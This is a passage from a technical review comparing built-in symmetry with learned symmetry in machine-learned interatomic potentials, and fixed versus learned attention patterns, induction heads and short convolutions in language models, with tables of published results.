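Higher orders describe finer angular detail but require more computation. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* that the computation for a straightforward product grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 2 to order 4 takes 64 times as much. Faster formulations reduce this to the third power. Designers therefore rarely go beyond order 4, but stopping too low can leave the network without directional information it needs. Around an atom whose neighbours form a perfect octahedron, for example, every directional pattern below order 4 cancels out, and no product of lower-order features can recover the order-4 pattern.

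An unconstrained model uses none of this. It receives the raw arrows between atoms and trains on randomly rotated copies of each structure, with the forces rotated to match. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many copies a network would need to learn each symmetry this way. They assumed that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, about a tenth of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond.

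| Symmetry | Rough number of copies |
|---|---|
| Inversion (mirror image through a point) | 2 |
| Rotation, with neighbours up to 4 Å away | 20,000 |
| Translation, in a repeating cell 10 Å wide | 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | 30!, or about $3\times10^{32}$ |

The figure for rotation is probably too low, because it counts the directions in which a neighbour can lie but not the rotations about each direction, which would multiply it by about 250. The better argument is that rotations repeat after a full turn, so a finite set of copies covers them, while a molecule outside a repeating cell can move any distance. Large datasets also contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Nearly every "unconstrained" potential still has translation and reordering built in, because it uses positions relative to neighbours and sums over them. The dispute is over rotation and, in some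 models, energy conservation.

### AlphaFold and the turn to plainer networks

The best-known model to drop the constraint is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures. AlphaFold 2 (2021) ends in a module that treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, and its attention scores do not change when the whole protein is rotated. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced this with a module that works on atom coordinates and learns about rotation from randomly rotated copies. A 2023 model of conformers, the shapes that a flexible molecule can take, also dropped the constraint. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues say in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024) that the developers of both models had found no benefit in equivariant architectures. AlphaFold 3 shows that a model can succeed without the constraint, but it changed in too many other ways to show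 whether the constraint would have helped.

Interatomic potentials followed the same pattern. *Smooth, exact rotational symmetrization for deep learning on point clouds* (2023) introduced the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which beat most equivariant models of its day but fell slightly short of MACE, a widely used equivariant potential. Two years later, its developers trained a general-purpose version on a dataset orders of magnitude smaller than those behind the leading models. *PET-MAD, a lightweight universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling* (2025) reports that this model's predictions were still rotationally invariant to a high degree of accuracy, which is surprising if learning a symmetry requires enormous amounts of data.

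Designers still build in symmetry when it takes no extra work. *ZATOM-1* (Morehead, Cretu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plain transformer that generates both molecules and crystals. For molecules, the model learns rotational symmetry from rotated copies of the training examples. For crystals, it receives each atom's position within the repeating cell, along with the cell's side lengths and angles. These numbers don't change when the crystal rotates, so the model doesn't have to learn the symmetry.

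### Two attempts to measure the gap

Brehmer and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, though on colliding objects instead of molecules. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and hit one another. Given the objects at two moments, the model had to predict the next. The physics is the same in any orientation, provided that gravity turns with the scene. They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant network with a very similar layout, and found the best loss that each could reach for budgets of $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations:

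$$L_{\text{standard}} = 1.03\,C^{-0.268} \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = 0.14\,C^{-0.236}$$

The equivariant model's loss was about half the other model's at every budget. The two fitted exponents agree within their margins of error, so the advantage looks like a constant factor. The best-fit values imply that it shrinks slightly, from 2.3 to 1.8 over the tested range, and disappears near $10^{27}$ operations, but that is much too far beyond the tested range to trust.

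At these exponents, halving the loss is equivalent to using roughly 13 times the computation. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and models with equal counts differed by up to ten times in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware inefficiently because it consists of many small operations. Much of its 13-fold advantage might disappear if computation were measured by training time.

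They also held the amount of training computation fixed and varied the amount of distinct data. With little data, the equivariant model was far ahead, but augmenting the data with rotated copies closed the gap once the standard transformer had gone over the same examples thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead. Augmentation therefore made up for a lack of data, but not for the extra computation that the standard transformer needed.

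In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got a more dramatic result from real molecules. They trained four families of networks on 34 million electrically neutral molecules, showing each molecule once, and fitted scaling exponents for computation, data and the number of weights.

| Family | Treatment of rotation | Exponent, computation | Exponent, data | Exponent, weights |
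|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Unconstrained | 0.142 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| EGNN | Arrows (order 1) | 0.173 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| eSEN | Features of order 2 and above | 0.403 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

A tenfold increase in computation cuts the unconstrained network's loss by 28% and eSEN's by 60%, so the gap widens with scale, contrary to what *The Bitter Lesson* would predict. The ranking also held with training measured in GPU-hours, and within the eSEN family, loss fell faster with computation as the highest order increased from 2 to 4. These results assume that the loss has no floor. If it has one, this assumption understates the scaling exponent most for the model closest to the floor, so it probably doesn't explain the ranking.

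Teaching the unconstrained network the symmetry during training did not change its scaling exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a training penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule, which multiplied the computation by six and left the exponent for computation unchanged. In another experiment, they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. The network overfitted without rotated copies, but adding them returned its exponent to about 0.14, and eSEN's lead continued to grow. They conclude that designers should not leave a model to discover fundamental symmetries, especially at scale.

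The table supports a narrower conclusion. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all built to respect rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The exponent is only 0.03 higher for the simplest constrained network than for the unconstrained one. Most of the improvement comes with richer descriptions of angles, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not test an unconstrained network with comparable angular detail.

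Their unconstrained network was also a weak baseline. Plain transformers trained unstably on this task, so all four families pass messages between neighbouring atoms. The unconstrained version got worse as they added layers. Each model had to fit in the 40 gigabytes of a single GPU, and they enlarged models only by making them wider. They describe the experiments, which cover a single task, as academic-scale.

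### Larger models without the constraint

Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, worked at a larger scale with AllScAIP, a potential from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley. It applies attention within each atom's neighbourhood and then across all the atoms at once, and it does not enforce rotational symmetry. One optional part can feed the angles between bonds into the attention scores, and another can feed in the distances between atoms. Qu and colleagues trained the model with both parts and with neither, at two sizes and on two amounts of data. The table gives the average error in energy (thousandths of an electronvolt per atom) and in force (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström).

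| Weights (millions) | Training molecules (millions) | Energy error, with / without | Force error, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4 | 1.46 / 1.75 | 9.35 / 10.21 |
| 85 | 4 | 1.16 / 1.25 | 6.88 / 7.55 |
| 35 | 102 | 0.85 / 0.98 | 6.61 / 7.22 |
| 85 | 102 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 5.10 / 5.23 |

The geometric parts clearly help in the first three rows. In the last row, removing them makes the energies 4% better and the forces 3% worse. The smaller network still benefits from them on 102 million molecules, so data alone does not explain the change. Removing them also makes the 85-million-weight model about 3.6 times as fast in simulations, so a designer working at that scale would probably leave them out.

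Attention across all the atoms remained useful. Without it and the geometric parts, the largest model's energy error on 102 million molecules rises from 0.64 to 0.96. Attention encodes almost nothing about physics. It only lets distant atoms exchange information, which is the sort of general method Sutton recommends.

The experiment has two limitations. Training made 10 passes over the 102 million molecules and 80 over the 4 million, so the larger runs also saw about three times as many examples in total. AllScAIP never enforces rotational symmetry, so the comparison tests optional geometric hints, not a hard constraint.

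PET challenges equivariant models more directly. It treats each link between an atom and a neighbour as a token, and the tokens within a neighbourhood attend to one another as words do in a language model. Bigi and colleagues report that PET, when trained on large datasets, can be faster and more accurate than constrained models, although unconstrained models often need more passes through the data. Some versions predict forces directly instead of computing them from the slope of the energy. These versions are two to three times faster but do not conserve energy exactly.

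Abbott and colleagues extended PET to quantities with more complicated symmetry, including the magnetic shielding of nuclei and the electron density. One benchmark included quantities of angular order up to 6. MACE models whose features stopped at lower orders failed on the higher ones, while those with features up to order 6 succeeded. PET also succeeded, and its smallest version ran 1.7 times as fast as a MACE model of the same size with features up to order 6.

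The largest savings are in memory. On a single GPU, the largest PET held 14 times as many atoms as NequIP-L, an equivariant model of the electron density. For another pair of models, which predict how molecules respond to electric fields, the ratio was two.

Accuracy is harder to compare, because Abbott and colleagues used the rival models as their developers had released them. When PET was trained on the same version of the electron-density data as NequIP-L, it only roughly matched NequIP-L's accuracy, and only after extra training with a better loss function. PET was more accurate, with about a third of the compute to run, when they also switched to a better-behaved version of the target, but nobody has trained NequIP-L on that version.

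### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an unconstrained model. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a plain message-passing network that could not benefit from depth. PET and AllScAIP are attention models with up to 65 and 85 million weights, and their developers have spent years improving them. An equivariant model that beats the first kind may well not beat the second. Equally, neither Abbott and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues, in their ablations, trained an equivariant family at several sizes and retuned it at each, so they cannot rule out that a design like eSEN would outperform theirs.

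Brehmer and colleagues counted operations, which favors equivariant networks because they use hardware less efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured time and still found steeper scaling lines for the constrained models, so counting operations can't fully explain their advantage. But both studies measured training. A simulation may call a potential millions of times, and then PET's speed and small memory footprint matter more than the compute used to train it. Someone who wants the lowest error for a given amount of training compute and someone who wants to simulate a large system for a long time could reasonably choose different models.

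The amount of data also differs. Training made one pass over 34 million molecules in one case and ten passes over 102 million in the other. An unconstrained network may need to reach a certain size, and train on enough molecules, before it can learn rotation efficiently. That would reconcile the two results, but no experiment described here tests it. A test would require training a strong unconstrained model and a strong equivariant one on the same molecules, over a wide range of model sizes, and timing both.

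In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) treat the question of whether to build in rotational symmetry as unsettled. They note that the data savings from equivariance often disappear in comparisons that account for the extra weights it adds, and that scaling laws for these potentials have been little studied. Their co-authors include senior members of the AllScAIP and PET teams, who might have been expected to call the question settled in their favor.

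### How exact learned symmetry is

An unconstrained model is only approximately symmetric under rotation. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 published potentials by rotating clusters of atoms and measuring how far the predictions departed from exact rotational symmetry. A model that departs by $d$ scores $e^{-d/\lambda}$, where the tolerance $\lambda$ is one part in a thousand. Models with built-in rotational symmetry mostly scored 0.98 or more, and often 1.000. Every PET, ORB (another unconstrained family) and AllScAIP model scored 0.000.

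The scale is strict, so a low score can reflect a small error. A departure of one part in a hundred scores less than 0.0001. Most of the models also compute in single precision, which lowers their scores somewhat. The largest PET model averages 0.75 over all fourteen tests, which also cover properties such as smoothness and energy conservation. Hänseroth and Dreßler do not read their results as a case against any type of architecture.

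Whether the error due to orientation matters depends on its size relative to the model's other errors. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott et al., 2026) examines a PET potential in which this error was typically 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces. Rotating the atoms by a random angle at every step of a simulation takes little extra computation and keeps errors from building up in one direction. Averaging the predictions over many orientations removes most of the remaining error, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of orientations.

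The problem is more serious for the electron density. Abbott and colleagues found that at orders 3 and 4 the symmetry error remained at least half as large as the rest of the error, even in their largest model. But symmetry error can also serve as a warning, which an exactly equivariant model cannot give. When PET predicted a molecule's infrared spectrum badly, the prediction usually also depended heavily on the molecule's orientation. Averaging over orientations rarely fixed the prediction, because the underlying problem was that the training data hardly covered the relevant chemistry.

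### Where the symmetry appears inside the network

Domina and colleagues also used PET's internal activity to decide what to build in, which makes their work the closest match to the proposal that designers should learn from trained models. They rotated the input through many orientations and recorded how the activity in each layer responded. They then calculated the share of activity at each angular order, such as the part that stays the same and the part that turns like an arrow. They did this throughout 2,000 passes over the training data.

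Before training, nearly all of the network's output has order 0. Even its force predictions behave like plain numbers for about the first 20 training passes, although forces are vectors. The vector part then becomes dominant quite suddenly. The order-2 part of the stress (the forces that deform a crystal's cell) emerges only after about 200 passes.

The orders present also differ between layers. The inputs contain only orders 0 and 1. Attention mixes links with different directions, which creates higher orders, most strongly in the features that describe links between atoms. Combining the outputs of the message-passing layers suppresses almost everything above order 2. The last hidden layer again contains a mixture of orders, and a final linear step removes what is not needed for the prediction. The network as a whole is nearly equivariant, although most of its layers contain a mixture of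 orders.

Because the trained network uses high orders sparingly, they suggested that an equivariant design could keep to low orders in most places and use higher ones where atoms exchange messages. They did not test this.

They tested a change to PET itself. The analysis suggested that PET would struggle with quantities of high angular order, so they trained it to predict only the order-8 part of the electron density. After 2,000 passes it had learned nothing and predicted zero. They then replaced the distances and arrows at the input with spherical harmonics, which are ready-made angular patterns, up to a chosen order. The network still failed with patterns up to order 2, but it learned the target with patterns up to order 4 or order 8. The rest of the network stayed unconstrained, and the new inputs added almost no computation.

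The useful structure was missing from the trained network, so this was not copying. Convolution is likewise usually missing from trained fully connected networks. Looking inside a model can help a designer see what training fails to produce.

The benefit appeared on an isolated order-8 target, a stress test that few users will need, and it did not carry over to more ordinary tasks. When Abbott and colleagues, whose members overlap with the first team's, trained PET on the full electron density and other properties, the special inputs made little difference, and the team went back to the standard ones.

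The earlier analysis had shown the last linear step filtering a mixture of orders, so Abbott and colleagues tried giving each order its own small output network, which worked better. For the shielding of carbon nuclei, this cut the symmetry error by 13 to 25% in the two largest models, which have 25 and 65 million weights. Retraining the same design from a different random start changes the error by 7 to 13%, so the effect is real but not large. In the smallest models, the separate outputs gave no gain on this task or did slight harm. The benefit grew with model size over the range tested, but it was mostly in symmetry, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved only slightly.

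## Hand-set attention patterns and n-gram heads in language models

Inspecting the molecular models mostly revealed what training had failed to produce, whereas researchers working on language models could copy learned structure more directly. They found simple patterns recurring in where trained attention heads attend, and built models in which some heads follow those patterns from the start.

Early evidence came from translation transformers. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined models with 48 attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They called a head positional if its strongest attention went to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the token just before or just after. They then added a penalty that switched heads off. Positional heads and heads that track grammatical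 relations were switched off last. With only 10 of the 48 heads left, an English–Russian model stayed within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found similar heads in BERT, a Google language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Four of its 144 heads gave more than half their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one.

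Nine of 144 heads is a small share, while other studies describe most heads as positional, partly because the studies measure different things. In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) trained a small English–German model and recorded only where each head's attention peaked. Most heads peaked near the current token, but a head can peak there and still spread most of its attention elsewhere.

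### Fixing the patterns in advance

You et al. replaced the learned attention weights with a bell curve. Each head gives a weight of 0.40 to one chosen token, 0.24 to each of that token's neighbours and 0.054 to each token two steps away, whatever the words are. Encoder heads centre the curve on the token before or after the current one. Decoder heads centre it on the previous or current token, because the decoder cannot see words it has not yet written. The network still learns what to copy from each position.

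This covers self-attention, in which tokens attend to others in the same sentence. The decoder also uses cross-attention to find the relevant words in the source sentence. You et al. tried hand-setting cross-attention too, estimating the matching position from the average ratio of sentence lengths. In a last variant, they kept self-attention fixed and allowed a single learned cross-attention head in the decoder's final layer. The table gives BLEU scores.

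| Direction | Training sentence pairs | All learned | Self-attention fixed | Cross-attention fixed too | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German to English | 197,000 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English to Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese to English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
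| English to Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Romanian to English | 612,000 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English to French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Using fixed patterns for self-attention changes the score very little, but using them for cross-attention lowers it by 4.7 to 10.3 points. This is probably because the position of the matching source word depends on the sentence. German often puts a verb at the end of a clause, for instance, so a fixed offset can't reliably locate it. One learned head recovers most of the loss.

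Some local mixing is still necessary. When You and colleagues removed self-attention altogether from the English–Romanian model, its score fell from 33.0 to 27.0. A fixed window of three tokens, which makes the layer a small convolution over neighbouring tokens, did about as well as the full bell curve. The feed-forward blocks seem to make up for some of the lost flexibility, because removing them hurt the fixed model more than the learned one.

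Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, worked on the same idea at the same time but fixed attention only in the encoder. They set seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer by hand. Three attend entirely to the current, previous and next token respectively. One covers everything further to the left and one everything further to the right, both with more weight on nearer words. Another favours the start of the sentence, and another the end. The eighth head is trained as usual.

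| Direction | Training sentence pairs | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean to English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 |
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 |
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 |
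| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 |
| English to German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 |

For German to English, the fixed heads are 2.1 points ahead with 159,000 sentence pairs, 0.4 behind with 2.9 million and 0.6 behind with 11.5 million. The test sets differ between sizes, and both deficits are small, with the one at 2.9 million pairs not statistically significant. But You and colleagues also saw their only gains on their smallest dataset and their largest loss on their biggest. Both results resemble the comparison between vision transformers and convolutional networks, where built-in structure helped most when data was scarce.

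When Raganato and colleagues fixed the one learned head too, scores barely changed. Switching that head off in an already trained model lowered performance more, particularly when the model had to choose between meanings of the same word. Accuracy on one test of this skill fell from 83.4% to 81.6%, and from 79.3% to 76.1% in a model with a one-layer decoder. Heads that attend to neighbouring words are apparently poor at finding the distant word that resolves an ambiguity.

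### Induction heads and n-gram heads

A positional head can be hard-coded because its target is always the same distance away. Other heads choose their target by its content, and there a designer can fix only the matching rule. The best-known example is the induction head, which Anthropic researchers first described in 2021 in transformers with two layers. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers cooperate to predict B:

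1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the one after it. The list of numbers for B now records that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the second A and searches for tokens that record a preceding A. It finds B.
3. The induction head copies B, which raises the probability that the model will output B next.

An induction head predicts that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B will follow when A appears again. It relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, the same kind of positional head that Voita and colleagues found in translation models. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it does not depend on memorised phrases. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form during a short period early in training,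 just as the models become much better at using earlier text. They suggested that these heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They showed this for small models without feed-forward blocks by removing the heads, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and an n-gram head requires a longer match. It attends from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ only if the $n$ tokens before $j$ are the same as the latest $n$ tokens of the text:

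$$w_{ij}\propto \mathbf{1}\left[x_{j-k}=x_{i-k+1}\ \text{for}\ k=1,\dots,n\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $n=1$, this is the induction head. If $n=2$ and the text ends in "New York", the head attends equally to each token that followed an earlier "New York".

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports n-gram heads in transformers trained on artificial languages. Each example contained 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated language, and the model had to predict each next symbol. In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous symbol, and the head in layer 5 attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two symbols. Larger transformers' predictions were closer to those of a simple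 program that counts three-symbol sequences than to the language's true rules.

The researchers then built n-gram heads into an ordinary transformer and into RetNet and GLA, two architectures that keep a running summary of earlier text instead of a full record. A fixed rule decides where each head attends, and learned weights transform what it copies. Training could shrink those weights to nothing, so the model need not use the heads. On the artificial languages, GLA's share of valid predictions rose from 53% to 95%, slightly above the plain transformer's 93%.

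They also trained small language models, with 340 million weights, on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. They replaced the second layer and the second-to-last layer with sets of heads that match one, two and three tokens. They measured perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

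| Architecture | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, with n-gram heads | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |

A 6.7% drop in perplexity is a drop of about 2.5% in the loss. Longer matches were important, since heads that match a single token improved GLA by only 0.7%. Surprisingly, the transformer gained most, although it was the best of the three at learning these heads unaided. Akyürek and colleagues infer that models of this size are bad at learning n-gram heads from ordinary text. The transformer may also have gained most because it had the most room to improve. Even with the added heads, it did slightly worse than GLA without them. The experiments used only one model size, so they don't show whether the gain would hold for larger models.

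### Larger models

Larger models learn induction heads on their own. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, by how strongly they showed the induction pattern on random text. They then replaced the output of the top 1% with its average value. On a task where the model sees ten labelled examples and must decide whether a new sequence of letters repeats, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

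So a designer cannot add induction to a large model that lacks it. What remains possible is to make it easier to learn, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) of the Chinese company Baichuan tried to do in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. In ordinary attention, each token supplies a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which the head copies. An induction head needs to match A but copy B. Xu and colleagues therefore let each head blend a token's key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ with those of the token before:

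$$\hat{k}_i=\alpha_1 k_i+\alpha_2 k_{i-1},\qquad \hat{v}_i=\beta_1 v_i+\beta_2 v_{i-1}$$

The four multipliers are learned. If $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ are 1 and the other two are 0, B has A's key and B's own value, and a single layer can do induction. Other settings give ordinary attention.

In a model with 2.9 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens, the change raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5 to 38.6. In a model with 19 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens, it raised the average from 38.1 to 38.8. In a separate test with 10 billion training tokens per model, the modified model had lower loss at all three sizes tested, between 1.5 and 13 billion weights. The benchmark gain was smaller in the larger model, but the two pairs of runs also differed in data and learning rate, and Xu and colleagues ran most experiments only once.

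After training, the multipliers for only 17 of the 128 sets of keys and values in the 2.9-billion-weight model leaned towards the induction arrangement. The random starting values would have put about 32 there, so training moved heads away from it on balance. A model needs only a few induction heads, and some of the benefit probably comes from mixing neighbouring tokens in other ways.

*Memory Mosaics at scale* (Zhang and Bottou, 2025) replaces attention with a design in which keys summarise the recent past and values summarise the near future, so that every unit can do induction in one layer. Zhang and Bottou trained a version with 9.9 billion weights on a trillion tokens and compared it with a transformer with 8.8 billion. The two scored about the same on 13 common benchmarks, at 56.8 and 57.1. But their model scored 53.4 and the transformer 41.1 on questions about one of many unrelated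 documents in a 32,000-token prompt. A transformer trained on eight times as much data scored 46.9 on the same task.

This is the best evidence that building in induction can still help at billions of weights, but the gain is in tasks that depend on new information in the prompt. The design also differs from a transformer in several other ways, such as having no position codes, so it is hard to attribute the gain to induction alone.

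### Why neither design became standard

Fixed self-attention saved too little time to justify even a small loss of quality. In the English–Romanian model, it made decoding 6% faster, and removing self-attention would have made it only 12% faster, because the feed-forward blocks take up most of the time. The field also moved from translation models to general language models, most of which have no separate encoder. When such a model translates, the source sentence is part of the same text as the translation, so self-attention also has to do what cross-attention did. Making every head attend only to neighbouring tokens would presumably cause the same failure as in the first table.

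Hard-coded n-gram heads are also less flexible than learned ones. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit counts only exact matches when its attention weights are very large. With moderate weights, it also uses shorter and partial matches, much as older statistical language models did when a phrase was too rare to count reliably. An exact three-token head has nothing to attend to if the last three tokens have never occurred together before. Heads that match one, two and three tokens, as in the models of Akyürek and colleagues, can fall back on shorter matches, but they cannot treat "car" and "vehicle" as a match. Crosbie and Shutova found that induction heads in large models help with such loose matches.

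Windowed attention may have grown out of the observation about nearby tokens. It lets a head attend only to the most recent tokens, often a few thousand at most, though the weights within the window are still learned. Google's open Gemma 3 models of 2025 use mostly windowed layers, with a full-attention layer every so often. The main reason for using windows is to reduce computation. In a text of 32,000 tokens, full attention compares about 512 million pairs of tokens, while a window of 1,000 needs about 32 million.

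Windowed attention keeps only the weakest assumption of the fixed designs, that much of the useful information is nearby, and lets the model learn how to use it. The full-attention layers are essential. Zhang and Bottou point out that a model with only windowed attention must fail their test when there are many documents, because the relevant one is outside the window by the time the question appears.

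Their own model also treats nearby and distant tokens separately, and this separation did come from inspecting attention patterns. They plotted how much attention the last token gave to each earlier position in a trained transformer and in their earlier design. In the earlier design, attention depended strongly on distance for nearby tokens but hardly at all for distant ones. They therefore gave the new model a short-term memory of the last 256 tokens and a separate long-term memory that skips the most recent tokens. Adding the same split to a small ordinary transformer did not improve its in-context learning.

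## Layers that mix neighbouring tokens

To continue the sequence A B … A with B, an induction head needs an earlier head to have recorded, at B's position, that A came just before. Moving information one token to the right is one of the simplest ways to mix tokens, but a transformer can do it only through attention. Trained models such as BERT have heads that mostly do this, called previous-token heads.

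An attention head scores every pair of tokens that it could connect. In a text of 4,096 tokens, where each token can attend to itself and everything before it, that makes about 8.4 million scores. A previous-token head needs only 4,095 of them, and a designer could list them before training starts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025) likens using attention for this to shooting a bird with a cannon in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*.

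Position codes help a little. The usual kind, rotary position encoding, makes a head's attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. This makes neighbours easier to find, but the head still has to pick them out.

Allen-Zhu measured the waste on a toy task, recalling tokens from a 500-token sequence. A two-layer transformer solved the task perfectly with only 16 numbers to represent each token. A one-layer transformer needed 128, probably because it had to gather most of the sequence into one place and use its feed-forward block to pick out the answer. When he gave the one-layer model a direct link between neighbouring tokens, 16 numbers were enough again.

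### Short convolutions before Canon

An automated search found such a link between neighbouring tokens. In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) wrote the transformer as a short program of basic operations and randomly changed copies of it. They trained each variant on a small fixed budget, made new variants from those with the lowest perplexity, and repeated this for about 25,000 programs. They had to start from the transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length broke down within five minutes of training.

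The winning program contained some changes that did nothing, such as multiplying its internal values by −1.12. Two changes produced most of the gain. One squared the output of the non-linear function in the feed-forward block, and the other added a convolution over three tokens to each head's queries, keys and values. (A query is the list of numbers that a head matches against other tokens' keys.) Both changes slow each training step, but the model needs so many fewer steps that total computation falls. With 500 million weights, Primer needed 4.2 times less computation than a standard Google transformer to reach the same quality. In a different setup with 1.9 billion weights, it needed three times less.

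So and colleagues report that the savings grow with the amount of training. Only part of the savings comes from the convolution, since squaring was the more effective change. Still, a search that selected programs only by their loss found a component that does the job of a previous-token head, without anyone having to look inside a model.

Designers of linear models deliberately added the same component. These models keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows in proportion to text length. H3 included a short convolution in 2022, and Mamba and Gated DeltaNet later did the same. The developers of GLA (Gated Linear Attention), another linear model, added the convolution to their code after publishing their paper. The Baichuan researchers used a similar method with a window of two tokens, blending each key and value with the previous token's.

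### The Canon layer

Allen-Zhu's version is called a Canon layer, after the musical form in which a melody returns at fixed delays. Let $h_t$ be a list of numbers that the model holds for token $t$. A Canon layer replaces it with

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j\odot h_{t-j}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate, and $w_0$ to $w_3$ are lists of learned weights that stay the same at every position. Each output coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of that coordinate's values at the current token and the three before it. This is a one-dimensional version of the convolution used in image recognition, except that coordinates never mix, so it needs only four weights per coordinate.

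The first term, $h_t$, makes the layer optional, since training can shrink the other terms to zero and leave the input unchanged. Primer and Mamba lack this term. When Allen-Zhu removed it from his transformers, training became slower and less stable.

A Canon layer can go in four places within a transformer layer. The last column gives the change in training time per step for a model with 4 billion weights, measured with code that merges each Canon layer with a neighbouring operation.

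| Position | What the Canon layer acts on | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| A | The input to the attention block | 3.2–3.6% longer, together with C |
| B | The queries, keys and values inside the attention block | 0.8–2.0% shorter |
| C | The input to the feed-forward block | Counted with A |
| D | The values inside the feed-forward block, before its non-linear function | 0.7–0.9% longer |
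| All four | | 2.1–3.3% longer |

Position B saves time only because the merged code is faster than the standard code it replaces. Allen-Zhu's first, unmerged implementation added 12.4% to the time for computing predictions and 14.1% to the time for computing the weight updates. Canon layers at all four positions together add only 0.15% to the number of weights in a 1.3-billion-weight transformer and 0.07% in an 8-billion-weight one. The share falls because a Canon layer's weights grow in proportion to the model's width, while most of the other weights grow with the square of the width.

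Allen-Zhu developed Canon layers by training small transformers on artificial tasks, not by dissecting a large model. The idea grew out of earlier work on artificial grammars, where replacing learned attention with plain averages over recent tokens worked almost as well as a standard transformer with rotary codes. He uses the previous-token argument to explain why a local link should help, but he left analysis of the models' internals out of the paper. Although this structure does appear in trained models, the people who built it into architectures mostly did not get the idea from studying those models' internals.

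### Clear gains on artificial tasks

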